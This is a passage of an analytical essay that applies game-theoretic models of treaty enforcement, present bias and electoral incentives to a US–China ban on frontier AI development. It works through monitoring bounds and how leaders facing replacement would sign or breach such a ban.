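The response window is this catch-up time minus the time that the compliant country needs to restart its own development, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. During the window, monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance of catching it within a window of w months is $1-e^{-mw}$. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in a race, and one who is not caught gets the temptation payoff. In the letters of the basic game, Gan's example values are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Compliance is at least as good as the gamble if

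$$e^{-mw}T + (1-e^{-mw})P \le R, \quad\text{or}\quad m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-P}{R-P} = \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

This is the deterrence bound, the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, and it rises as the window shrinks. A participation bound also applies, because neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. That gain is $R-P = 1.5$, and each unit of m costs each country 27, so m can be at most about 0.056 findings per month. The two bounds meet when the window is 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

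| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring (a race pays 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence gives only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. In the example, that is enough to make a secret programme not worth the risk, but a government that tried one anyway would succeed about two times in three.

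Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and to strategic control, and describes the other national values as illustrative too, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If a restart takes two months, the agreement ends earlier, at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leading country and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the baseline cost. If the agreement also commits both sides to equal safety research, verified by monitoring, it lasts until month 25.5. Gan considers one decision at a time and does not model repeated renewal, which could make cooperation easier.

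It is also debatable whether a breach is decisive once the follower overtakes the leading country. Gan assumes that the leading country, which has complied with the ban, then loses its strategic position. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leading country restarts on schedule and still reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 39.6. The follower gains little from the breach unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

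The argument that accumulating chips shorten the response window depends much less on the chosen payoffs. Gan finds that the window shrinks in every variation that starts with one. In a pause meant to last five years, as in Plan A, monitoring that is fast enough in the first year may therefore be too slow in the third.

### A leader with one year left

Gan models each government as a unitary actor that counts the final outcome in full. Gan notes that if governments discounted the future, a late finding of cheating would matter less to the cheater, so deterrence would need more monitoring. A leader close to leaving office is an extreme case of such discounting, and the same example values show how large the effect is.

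Suppose that a leader leaves in s months, ignores what follows, and receives the benefits of cheating month by month from the start. A finding ten months into a final year now costs the leader only two months of racing. The leader keeps the ban if

$$\frac{1-e^{-ms}}{ms} \le \frac{R-P}{T-P} = 0.68,$$

which requires m to be at least $0.82/s$. For a leader with twelve months left, that is 0.069 findings per month. This is more than twice the 0.032 that Gan's unitary government needs at the start of the pause, and above the 0.056 that the countries will pay for. On these assumptions, no acceptable amount of monitoring deters a leader with less than about fifteen months left.

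If the benefits arrive only when the cheater overtakes its rival, the result is reversed. At the start of the pause, overtaking the rival takes twelve months, so a leader with a year left in office has nothing to gain and needs no monitoring. A year into the pause, it takes 8.6 months, and the same leader would have more than three months to enjoy the benefits. As chips accumulate, the benefits move into the leader's term and the other side has less time to respond.

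Under Plan A's timetable, a re-elected American president who had signed the deal in 2029 would have one year left in office in January 2036, about twelve months into the pause. Gan's main example fixes the leading country's breakout time at twelve months. In a variant where breakout time shrinks as computing power grows, it is about seven months by then, and the countries can support the agreement only until month 12.4. The president could complete a breach before leaving office, just as the agreement was becoming too burdensome to protect.

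A short horizon also affects the leader who has to respond to a breach. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breach gains 1.2 in strategic value by restarting development, but loses 0.6 to development costs and 0.2 to added risk to everything else it values. If it gives all three their full weight, it restarts. But a leader may have to bear the development costs now, while the strategic value and the risk come later. If the leader gives those later effects less than 60% of their full weight, restarting isn't worthwhile. A rival who foresees this has no punishment to fear, and better monitoring would not help. For some leaders near the end of their term, tolerating a breach may be a bigger problem than committing one.

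The danger of the race can weaken the threat to restart it in the same way, even for a patient country. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe, the threat is not credible until 6.1 months into the pause, when safety research has reduced the danger enough. With that estimate and the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can be sustained only until month 10.4.

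### How people respond to a rival's unsafe move

The closest experiment on whether a real leader would respond is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han. Participants recruited online played a repeated race in pairs, as companies. Unsafe choices brought more money each round but raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. That chance grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

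Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The rate was about 56% both for people facing a maximum risk of 90% and for those facing 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that the 90% group would behave more safely. In the 10% group, which they added later, the rate was 64%. Their prediction that a person's general appetite for risk would matter also failed.

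The strongest pattern, which came from exploratory analysis, was that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development roughly doubled in the round after a rival did so. This suggests that people respond in kind, and quickly, when they can see what a rival has done. Evidence for the effect named in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead became less likely to choose unsafe development if both sides had just played safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice.

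The experiment can't show the effect of a short horizon, because the rule for ending the game was the same in every group. Unlike the parties to an AI ban, the players had no shared interest in restraint apart from the setback risk, since two unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two safe players earned 1 each. The prize was also small, at £2. The results support the basic game's assumption that a visible breach provokes a response, but they are weak evidence of how a president would weigh that response in the last year of a term.

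### Whether a breach would pay within one term

The available figures on how soon a breach would bring its benefits are mostly forecasts. Under Plan A, the relevant period runs from AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published 2026 forecasts for the length of this period have medians of 9 to 18 months. At that speed, the prize would arrive well within a four-year term, and the selfish leader would value it at 68% to 83% of its full worth. But each forecast also includes a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait, which is more than 3.6 years in the shortest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the longest. This leader would value the prize at 40% of its full worth after 3.6 years and at 2% after 15.5 years.

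Those forecasts are for a developer working openly at full speed, but a secret programme would have far fewer chips. In Gan's model, the pace of research at a given level of capability rises with the square root of the computing power used. Applying that rule to the 18-month case gives the following times for a secret programme to cover the whole stretch.

| Computing power compared with an open programme | If it keeps doubling every six months | If it stays fixed |
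|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 8 years |
| 1% | 4.3 years | 26 years |

These times leave out anything the programme learns or steals from others. They suggest that even imperfect controls on chips matter for leaders with short horizons. A programme limited to a small hidden stock of chips would produce results only after most elected leaders had left office, whereas a government that openly abandoned the ban and used all its data centres would see results within months.

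How soon a breach brings benefits also depends on how capable the ban allows AI to be. Plan A's high limit would leave a cheater little work to do. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much lower limit, a cheater would first have to recover the progress made since early 2025. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, even an unrestricted race already under way in 2026 takes until 2030 to reach superintelligence, and a secret programme starting from further back with fewer chips would take longer. Under the lower limit, a breach would therefore produce superintelligence, its largest benefit, only after most elected leaders' terms had ended, although less capable systems could be valuable sooner, especially for cyberattacks or weapons design.

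On this evidence, a secret breach would probably not benefit a country within one presidential term if the ban sets a low limit and chips are tightly controlled. It could if the limit is high and large data centres are still available. Under the stricter ban, a short-tenured leader therefore has a selfish reason to comply, but a government that expects to be in power when the programme succeeds does not.

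## Alternating governments and present bias

A government that expects a rival party may succeed it has a further reason to avoid the costs of a ban, because any money it saves may fund the rival's programmes. It may also want a ban that binds the rival. Together these motives produce present bias (β), an extra discount on everything after the current period. A government with a low discount factor cares less about the future, whereas a present-biased government plans to hold back later, but the government in office at that time wants to put it off again.

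### Why each government would start the ban next term

Suppose that one term of the ban costs the governing party 100, mostly in tax revenue from AI that it could have spent on its own priorities. The added safety is worth 85 to each party, whoever is in power. A party that expects to govern half the time counts next term's cost as only 75, because its rival may be the one that goes without the money. So the party in office prefers to develop AI this term, because 100 is more than 85, and to start the ban next term, because 75 is less than 85. When the next term begins, the party then in office faces the full cost of 100 and also prefers to wait, so the ban never starts even though both parties want it.

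A government with a constant discount factor would not behave like this, however impatient it was. It would discount next term's costs and benefits by the same proportion. A ban with costs of 100 and benefits of 85 would therefore look like a net loss in every term, so the government would not want to impose one on its successors.

The size of the bias depends on whether the party stays in power, and a party can stay in power through several changes of leader. Britain's five prime ministers from David Cameron to Rishi Sunak were all Conservatives, and only Sunak handed over to another party. The other four could each expect a Conservative successor to control any money the government had saved.

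### From public debt to present bias

Economists developed these ideas in the 1980s to explain why some rich countries borrowed so heavily in peacetime. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that want to spend public money on different things, such as defence and welfare. A government that borrows can spend the money on its own priority, while the cuts needed to repay the debt may fall on its rival's. In their model, a planner who was certain of staying in office would end up with no debt. Debt grows as the parties' priorities diverge and as the government's chance of re-election falls.

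In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) look instead at parties that disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government that expects a high-spending successor may borrow more than it would if it were staying, because the repayments will leave the successor less to spend. By the same logic, a left-wing government that expects to lose should pay off debt, so that its successor finds it easier to spend. The prospect of defeat can therefore make a government more or less prudent, depending on what it wants the next government to do.

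*An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (Pettersson Lidbom 2000) tested both models on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections. Right-wing governments certain to lose ran up 15% more debt than those certain to stay, while left-wing governments certain to lose ran up 11% less, as Persson and Svensson's model predicts. Nobody can observe how likely a government thought it was to lose, so Pettersson Lidbom inferred this partly from how often power changed hands in each municipality. The method fails if something else about these places both unseats governments and affects debt. Four earlier studies had found no systematic effect, but Pettersson Lidbom argues that national data cover too few elections, or countries too different to compare. The Swedish results are decent evidence that governments try to influence what happens after their own term.

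The link to present bias came later. Amador (2004), in *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, showed that a country whose parties alternate in power has the same problem as a hyperbolic consumer, someone who always intends to start saving tomorrow. Aguiar and Amador (2011), in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation*, give a simple version. Let θ be the value that a party puts on a unit of spending while it governs, divided by the value it puts on one on average, in and out of office. If holding office today gives no advantage in later elections, the party's weights on spending in successive periods are

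$$1,\quad \frac{\delta}{\theta},\quad \frac{\delta^2}{\theta},\quad \frac{\delta^3}{\theta},\ \dots$$

This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with $1/\theta$ as the present bias β. The extra discount applies only between now and the next period. With yearly periods, δ = 0.97 and β = 0.75, spending a year from now is valued 27% less than spending today, and each further year of delay lowers its value by only 3%. Spending ten years from now is still valued at 55% of spending today. A constant discount factor of 0.73 would give the same loss in the first year but leave only 4% after ten.

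These results assume that money is worth more to a party in office than in opposition, which may not be true. Prosperi (2015), in *Essays on the Political Economy of Debt in Emerging Countries*, finds that under standard assumptions about risk aversion, disagreement between parties leads governments to save. This is probably because a party that gets little money in opposition values any extra money more then. Such a party would have no reason to push the costs of a ban onto later governments.

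### A formula for present bias

Harstad and Kessler apply the idea to environmental treaties. In their model, a governing party's present bias is

$$\beta = \frac{b-(1-p)\Delta}{b}.$$

The party in power gives weight $b$ to the cost of restraint today. It will be in power in any given future period with probability $p$, and a unit of money is worth $\Delta$ more to a party in power than to one in opposition. A future cost therefore has an average weight of $b-(1-p)\Delta$.

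Take $b=1$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $p=0.5$. Money is then worth half as much to a party in opposition as in office, and

$$\beta = \frac{1-0.5\times 0.5}{1} = 0.75.$$

If polarisation raises Δ to 0.8, β falls to 0.6. If Δ stays at 0.5 but the party has an 80% chance of governing in future, β rises to 0.9. A party that is certain to stay in power has a β of 1, however much it disagrees with its opponents. Two parties in the same country can also differ in how short-sighted they are. *The Dynamics of Public Investment Under Persistent Electoral Advantage* (2013) models parties competing over local spending and finds that the party that usually wins is less short-sighted and invests a larger share of revenue. A country's patience could therefore change whenever power changes hands.

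In Harstad and Kessler's model, a present-biased government gives less weight to future costs but not to future harm, because pollution hurts a party just as much in opposition. So a government with a present-bias factor (β) of 0.75 wants its successors to cut pollution by a third more than they will choose to. A leader with low residual concern (ω) discounts both future costs and future harm.

Frequent turnover can benefit a country in other ways. Duarte reports that national performance improves by 0.34 standard deviations when an election brings in a new president or prime minister. But newly elected leaders also change more policies, and a long ban requires successive leaders to keep the same policy.

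### Using a treaty to bind the next government

A government can pass a law to restrain its successors, but the next government can usually repeal it. Harstad and Kessler point out that a successor who breaks a purely domestic commitment can make a new one and skip the punishment. A treaty is harder to restart because other countries have to agree. If a government could reliably bind its successors at home, such as through the constitution, it would have one less reason to sign a treaty.

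The standard theory of environmental treaties predicts that at most three countries will join. Each new member obliges all the others to cut more, because the treaty makes every member count the harm it does to the rest. Once the group is larger than three, a country does better by staying out and enjoying the others' cuts. Real treaties often have many more members, and Harstad and Kessler offer present bias as one explanation. A present-biased government already wants its successors to cut more, so some of what the treaty demands is a benefit to it. If $m$ is the number of members, a treaty can form when

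$$m \le 2+\sqrt{1+\frac{1-\beta^2}{(\varepsilon/\gamma)^2}}.$$

Here γ is the harm that a unit of a country's pollution does at home, and ε is the harm it does in each other country. When β is 1, at most three countries join. When β is 0.75 and the spillover ratio $\varepsilon/\gamma$ is 0.1, the square root is about 6.7 and up to eight countries join. If the ratio is instead 1, the square root is about 1.2 and the limit is again three.

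Whether the members then keep the treaty is a separate question. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) notes that a country decides whether to join once, but decides whether to comply every day. Harstad and Kessler assume that a breach makes the treaty collapse in the next period with probability $q$. Otherwise the others carry on as before. The treaty can survive only if

$$\beta > \frac{1}{\delta}-1,$$

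which is 0.11 when δ is 0.9. Meeting this condition does not guarantee compliance. The next table applies their two formulas with δ = 0.9, $q$ = 0.5 and a spillover ratio of 0.1.

| Present bias β | Most countries that would join | Most countries that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 3 | none |
| 0.9 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 12 | none |

As β declines, meaning that present bias gets stronger, the number of members that would comply rises and then falls. A moderate bias makes the treaty more valuable to a government, because breaking it would also free the government's successors, who would then do less than it would like. But complying costs money now, and the punishment for cheating comes later. A lower β also leads the members to agree on deeper cuts, which makes cheating more tempting. When the bias is very strong, these last two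 effects outweigh the first.

Present bias can even lead a government to accept duties that have no effect on what other countries do. Harstad and Kessler consider a treaty that requires every member to cut pollution by a fixed proportion more than it would alone. No government would join without present bias, but with a β of 0.75, every government would accept up to two-thirds more and would ideally choose one-third more. They give the example of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, which has grown from 23 countries to 172 although its duties do not expand much as members join.

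They describe such a treaty as self-enforcing, because a government that leaves makes itself worse off whatever the others do. This is true if leaving takes effect only in the next period. If the treaty requires the full two-thirds, a government that could stop complying at once would gain by doing so. The treaty therefore depends on legal devices that bind successors, such as long notice periods.

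The date when the duties start matters for the same reason. Harstad (2025) concludes in a set of lecture slides that treaties can take advantage of a government's present bias by specifying future commitments. If the duties start at once, the signing government has to bear the burden itself, and fewer countries join. Governments may also promise too much for the same reason. Battaglini and Harstad (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that leaders seeking re-election negotiate treaties that are both overambitious and weak.

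The evidence that governments use treaties to bind their successors is suggestive. Democracies join environmental treaties more often than autocracies, as the model predicts if parties alternate in power more often in democracies. But democracies also tend to be richer and have stronger environmental movements. Harstad and Kessler also cite Staiger and Tabellini's finding that international trade rules helped the American government make trade commitments at home that it could not have made otherwise. This is closer to the mechanism in the model, though tariffs are very different from superintelligence.

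### What changes when the treaty is an AI ban

In Harstad and Kessler's model, pollution builds up gradually and part of it decays each period. Small cuts cost very little, and each extra unit of pollution does the same amount of harm. A country that cheats for one period does limited damage, and the others still have time to respond. None of these conditions has to hold for an AI ban, where a single successful breach could be decisive and irreversible.

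The result about membership most clearly fails to carry over to a ban on AI. If a superintelligence that its makers could not control would be as dangerous to China as to the United States, the spillover ratio is close to 1. At that ratio, an agreement can have at most three members however low β is, because even a β of zero raises the limit only to 3.4. Some harms from AI, such as job losses or a government using AI against its own citizens, fall mainly on the country that develops it. But with a β of 0.75, this domestic harm would have to be at least 1.6 times as large as the shared harm to bring in even a fourth country. The limit matters less for a ban than for a climate treaty, since an agreement between the United States and China alone might be enough to start with, though present bias would not help them recruit anyone else.

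The result about compliance holds up somewhat better. With two countries, a spillover ratio of 1 and a δ of 0.9, governments without present bias keep the treaty if a breach has at least a 56% chance of making it collapse. With a β of 0.75, a 47% chance is enough. The required chance is lowest, at about 42%, when β is close to 0.47. So a moderate bias could make up for slightly worse monitoring, even when the harm is global. But in the model, a cheater who goes unpunished gains only some extra consumption while the other country keeps cutting pollution. The gain from secretly building a controllable superintelligence could be far larger, so monitoring would have to be much better than these figures suggest.

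Governments are unlikely to accept an AI ban regardless of what other countries do, whereas they might accept a duty to protect wetlands on those terms. In the pollution model, a country's best level of cuts does not depend on anyone else's. A 2025 version of Harstad and Kessler uses this kind of argument to explain why the Paris Agreement on climate change need not unravel if the United States leaves. But if the United States left an AI ban and began to race, China would risk being overtaken by continuing to hold back. An American government might like to bind its successors to a ban, but it would be unlikely to do so while China was free to build superintelligence.

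In Aguiar and Amador's model of economic growth, present bias only slows a country down. If citizens are as patient as world markets, investment eventually reaches the efficient level, because each government gives distant years nearly their full weight. But a breach of an AI ban may be irreversible, so every government has to keep the ban.

Exploiting a natural resource is a closer comparison than pollution. In *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) describes a government that can either conserve a resource or use it up for money. If the government expects its successor to use up the resource anyway, it has less reason to conserve today. Likewise, a president who expects the next one to break an AI ban has less reason to uphold it. Conversely, if outsiders credibly promise to pay for conservation in the next period, the current government also conserves more. Anything that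 made a future breach of the ban less likely, such as tighter control of chips, could similarly strengthen compliance now.

A government can cut pollution by a little more or a little less, but it either builds the forbidden system or doesn't. In the example with a cost of 100, a government wants to bind its successors only if a term of restraint is worth between 75 and 100 in safety. If it is worth less than 75, neither party wants a ban at any date. If it is worth more than 100, both would hold back without a treaty, at least if they could ignore what China was doing. Growing fear of losing control could push the value of restraint above 100 and make present bias irrelevant.

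### Two countries with different degrees of bias

Present bias probably affects the United States much more than China. Control of the American government regularly alternates between two parties with very different priorities, so $p$ is not far from a half and Δ may be large. The Chinese Communist Party expects to remain in power, so its β is close to 1 unless rival factions within it act like separate parties. A president might therefore sign a ban partly to restrain a future president, while Chinese leaders would sign mainly to restrain the United States. Nobody has measured Δ for AI policy. It could be large for tax revenue, which each party would spend differently, but small for military dominance, which each party might value equally whether or not it holds office.

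The American parties might also disagree about the ban itself. Each could then try to limit the other's choices through what it leaves behind, as governments do with debt in Persson and Svensson's model. A government that favoured the ban could dismantle large data centres, or invest heavily in narrow AI tools so that its successors had less to gain from general systems. Harstad describes a similar strategy in climate policy, where investing in green technology makes it easier for a country to keep its promises. A government that opposed the ban could build more data centres, or publish a powerful model for anyone to download. The ban's opponents have the more permanent option, because a later government can rebuild a data centre but cannot recall a published model.

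Even a government that wants to constrain its rivals can choose a rule that is too strict. *Trading budget deficits for public investment* (Bergmann and Moretti, 2026) compares rules for limiting government deficits. It finds that when present bias is moderate, having no rule is better than requiring a balanced budget, and a more flexible limit is better than either. The balanced-budget rule is best only when the bias is substantial. A ban that no future government could adjust would have a similar drawback if safety research advanced faster than expected, although relaxing a ban by mistake is much more dangerous than relaxing a deficit rule by mistake.

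Delaying the start would still make a ban easier to sign. Under Plan A, the pause would begin in 2035, six years after the deal, so a president who signed the deal and served only one term would have left office by then. But AI would keep advancing in the meantime, and the American government in 2035 would have the same reason to delay as the one that signed. If China also wanted more time, the two could agree to postpone the pause, and neither would punish the other. China's steadier government might insist on the original date if it still feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than it wanted one of its own.

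## What agreement a leader facing replacement will sign

Before the United States and China can keep an AI ban, they have to agree on how much computing power to allow, who inspects whose data centres, and what happens to the systems each side already has. A leader who expects to leave office soon may be quicker both to sign a ban and to break it.

Suppose a first-term American president is negotiating a ban with China in November 2031. The next election is a year away, and the president has an even chance of winning it. If the president loses, the other party will inherit whatever the two countries have signed.

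### Why patient governments take longer to agree

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as in the basic game, but also makes governments bargain harder, because good terms are worth more if they will last.

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In the first stage, each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives way, and each is worse off for every year without an agreement. In the second stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, and any cheating ends cooperation permanently (the "grim trigger").

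Let one state receive $x$ a year from its preferred deal and $y$ from the other, while its rival receives $1-x$ and $1-y$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the yearly costs of having no agreement, and let $r$ be the discount rate, which is close to zero for a patient state. If neither side gives way immediately, the average wait for an agreement is

$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)]}.$$

Once they have a deal, a state that receives $z$ a year from it will comply if

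$$rL \le \ln\frac{a+c}{a-z},$$

where $a$ is the yearly gain from cheating, $c$ is that state's yearly cost when cooperation breaks down, and $L$ is the time before the other side responds. A lower $r$ makes this condition easier to meet but lengthens the wait.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and each side loses 5 without an agreement. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the average wait for an agreement is one year. Fearon's discount rates are for states, but the same formulas work with leaders' effective discount factors. The table uses the losses from his example and assumes that cheating is worth 20 a year.

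| | Two selfish leaders (0.776 a year) | Two patient countries (0.97 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for an agreement | 5 months | 3.3 years |
| Slowest response that still deters the side with the worse deal | 11 months | 7.3 years |
| Slowest response that still deters the side with the better deal | 13 months | 9 years |

The selfish leaders sign years earlier, but they need much faster monitoring to keep what they have signed.

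Fearon assumes both sides have the same discount rate, but a president who wants to sign before November 2032 would be negotiating with Chinese leaders who have no election to win. In most theories of bargaining, the less patient side gets worse terms. The side that suffers less without an agreement also tends to get better terms, so the government less afraid of superintelligence would probably do better in the talks. A president who accepted poor terms to sign quickly would also leave the United States more tempted to cheat.

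Fearon finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. A five-year pause should therefore be easier to negotiate than a ban of several decades, because less depends on the terms.

A quick agreement can also be a sign that neither government expects it to last. If both expect the ban to fail whichever terms they choose, they have no reason to argue over the terms, and either can concede ones it doesn't intend to observe. Months of argument over the number of inspectors would suggest that both sides expected the ban to bind them. Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain why studies of real negotiations find little fear of cheating. Governments that expect an agreement to fail seldom negotiate seriously, so these studies mostly miss the cases where that fear is strongest.

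The result about delay depends on there being only two possible deals. If the governments can also propose compromises, theory gives no clear answer, and in some models they agree at once no matter how patient they are. An AI race could also end the talks if a developer reached superintelligence before the governments agreed. That risk works like a higher discount rate, so it would give even patient governments a reason to settle quickly.

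### Treaties designed to win an election

Leaders in Fearon's model want good terms for their country. In Battaglini and Harstad's model of weak treaties, the leader also wants to win the next election and chooses the treaty partly for that purpose.

The players are a governing party, an opposition party, the voters and a foreign government. The governing party and the foreign government first agree on a treaty and on the sanction for breaking it. Then the country votes. The winner either complies or accepts the sanction. One party finds compliance cheaper than the median voter does, and the other finds it more expensive. (The median voter is the one in the middle of the range of opinion, whose vote decides the election.)

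Suppose the party that favours the AI ban loses 40 by keeping it, the median voter loses 60 and the party that opposes it loses 80. Each party complies if the sanction is larger than its loss from keeping the ban.

| Sanction | Party that favours the ban | Party that opposes the ban | Which party the treaty helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Neither |
| 40 to 60 | Keeps it | Breaks it | The opponents |
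| 60 to 80 | Keeps it | Breaks it | The supporters |
| Above 80 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Neither |

A president who favours the ban does best in the election with a sanction just under 80. The rival party, which opposes the ban, would then break it and incur that penalty, while the median voter would rather comply at a cost of 60. A president who opposes the ban would choose a sanction just above 40. Voters would then expect the rival party, which favours the ban, to comply at a cost of 60 to them in order to avoid a penalty of little more than 40. Both presidents sign a weak treaty that lasts only if the party that favours the ban wins.

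A sanction above 80 would make the ban secure, but it would give the president no electoral advantage, because both parties would behave the same way after the election. Whether the president gives up that security depends on how much he or she values another term, Ψ. Suppose that American restraint is worth 100 to China, that China neither gains nor loses by imposing the sanction, and that the weak treaty raises the president's chance of re-election from 50% to 60%. If the president loses, the two governments forgo a joint benefit of 60 and the United States suffers a sanction of 80. The expected loss is 40% of 140, or 56. The expected gain is 10% of Ψ, so the president chooses the weak treaty if Ψ is more than 560.

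If voters cared enough about AI for the treaty to raise the president's chance of re-election to 70%, the threshold value of another term, above which the president would prefer a weak treaty, would fall to 210. Public attention can therefore make a weak treaty more tempting. A greater danger makes it less so: if American restraint were worth 1,000 to China and the president's chance were again 60%, the threshold would be 4,160. On these figures, electoral motives are most likely to weaken a ban when both governments think the stakes are fairly modest.

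The model assumes that the foreign government will certainly impose the agreed sanction. The main punishment for breaking an AI ban would be an open race, and no negotiator could set its severity. But Battaglini and Harstad find that an incumbent can produce a weak treaty even when the sanction is fixed or absent, by controlling investment that makes compliance easier. A president who favoured the ban could fund narrow AI tools enough for their own party to keep the ban, but not enough for the rival party to keep it. If China then threatened a harsher response to a breach, the president could cut the funding, and the ban would be no more secure than before.

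Incumbents also promise too much in this model. They expect a hostile successor to comply only in part, so they agree to deeper cuts to make up the difference. This logic fits pollution better than an AI ban, where partial compliance may achieve little.

Battaglini and Harstad's 2016 working paper cites the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as an example. American negotiators planned only to return emissions to their 1990 level. Then Vice President Al Gore, who was preparing to run for president, took charge and pushed for a 7% cut. The Senate was very unlikely to accept this unless his party won the next elections. The story fits the model well, but it is one case, and Gore may simply have wanted a larger cut.

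Their statistical evidence is mixed. Across 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, democracies were more likely to sign, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that treaties signed by democracies achieve less. In data on carbon dioxide emissions from 143 countries, that pattern appears only after controlling for fixed differences between countries. Without that control, treaties seem to achieve more in democracies.

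### When China would help a president win

China might care who governs the United States after the election, and could offer terms that help its preferred candidate. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models this possibility. In the model, a foreign government offers a domestic government concessions in return for its cooperation, and the domestic government accepts or refuses. The domestic country then holds an election between a party relatively friendly to the agreement and one relatively hostile to it. The agreement's value to the country then changes unexpectedly, and either government can propose new terms. If they don't agree on any, the existing offer stands, and the election winner decides whether to cooperate under it.

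A hostile party has an advantage in these later talks, because it can threaten more credibly to walk away. It is also more likely to lose an agreement that voters wanted to keep. Let $v_f$ and $v_h$ be the yearly value of the ban to the friendly and hostile parties without any concessions, $V$ its value to China, and $b$ the concession that China has already offered. The median voter prefers the hostile party if the ban's value to that voter is below

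$$\frac{v_f+v_h}{2}+(V-b).$$

With example values from Buisseret and Bernhardt, the friendly party would lose 1 from a ban without concessions, the hostile party would lose 3, and China would gain 6. If China has offered a concession of 3, the cut-off is 1, so even voters who would gain from the ban without a concession, but by less than 1, would vote for the hostile party in the hope of getting more out of China. If China raises its offer to 5, there is little left to extract, so the cut-off falls to −1 and more voters choose the friendly party to keep the agreement safe.

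This gives China a reason to be generous to a friendly president close to an election. It could, for instance, accept more inspections of its data centres or relax its export controls on rare-earth metals. If the election is near enough and the president values office enough, the two governments may even sign a deal whose immediate drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

A hostile president has the opposite incentive, because good terms would reassure voters that the ban was worth keeping and so help the friendly party. Whoever wins can still negotiate a deal after the election, so refusing one now sacrifices only the benefits until then. With the same values, those benefits are worth 3 a year to the two governments together. Suppose signing would cut the president's chance of another four-year term by 20 percentage points. If the election is a year away, the talks fail when the president values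 holding office at more than about 4 a year. With four years to go, the threshold rises to about 15 a year. A hostile president who does sign gets better terms than a friendly one would have, because China has to offer more to secure agreement.

This happens only if voters respond to the deal. Buisseret and Bernhardt find that the risk of replacement doesn't matter if the negotiations have no effect on the election. The two governments then sign whenever the agreement gives them an immediate joint benefit, regardless of who may hold power later.

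As evidence, they cite Rickard and Caraway's finding that the International Monetary Fund demands less strict labour-market reforms when it negotiates a loan within six months of an election. That fits a lender trying to help a friendly government, but the Fund might also accept weaker terms because stricter ones would be impossible to pass before a vote.

For AI, the most questionable assumption is that China wants the ban more than either American party does. The model leaves out the case in which the United States is more worried about superintelligence than China is and has to offer the concessions itself. The assumption that talks can resume after the election is also doubtful. A year's delay to an AI ban could allow progress that a later agreement cannot undo, whereas the same delay to a trade deal loses a year of trade.

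### A ban that both parties would ratify

When the political parties are far apart, a president may be unable to negotiate any ban that a successor would accept. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, models this problem for two countries that want to cut emissions. One country's government negotiates a treaty, an election follows, and the winner decides whether to ratify it. Both countries then set their emissions, following the treaty if it was ratified and choosing freely if it was not. The other country accepts any treaty that leaves it no worse off.

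Polarisation in this model is the distance, φ, between each party and the median voter. If φ is 0.2, the green party gives environmental damage 20% more weight than the median voter does, and the brown party gives it 20% less. The model does not include term length, but short election cycles matter because one government may negotiate a treaty and another may decide whether to ratify it.

In Spycher's numerical example, a green government can sign its ideal treaty and be confident that either party would ratify it only if φ is below about 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.20, it has to weaken the treaty to win over the brown party. Above 0.20, the brown party would reject anything the green government negotiated, so the government moves towards the median voter to improve its own chance of re-election. A brown government can sign treaties acceptable to both parties even when φ is above 0.5, because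 the green party would rather ratify a modest treaty than have none.

A party that cares a lot about holding office may reject an available compromise. With φ at 0.17, a green government does so if climate policy accounts for less than about 26% of what it gains from governing. It instead signs a stricter treaty that only it would ratify, to stand out from its rival. This raises its chance of re-election only from 55% to 55.07%. The example therefore gives little reason to think this motive would determine whether a ban succeeds, although an issue with higher stakes could move more votes.

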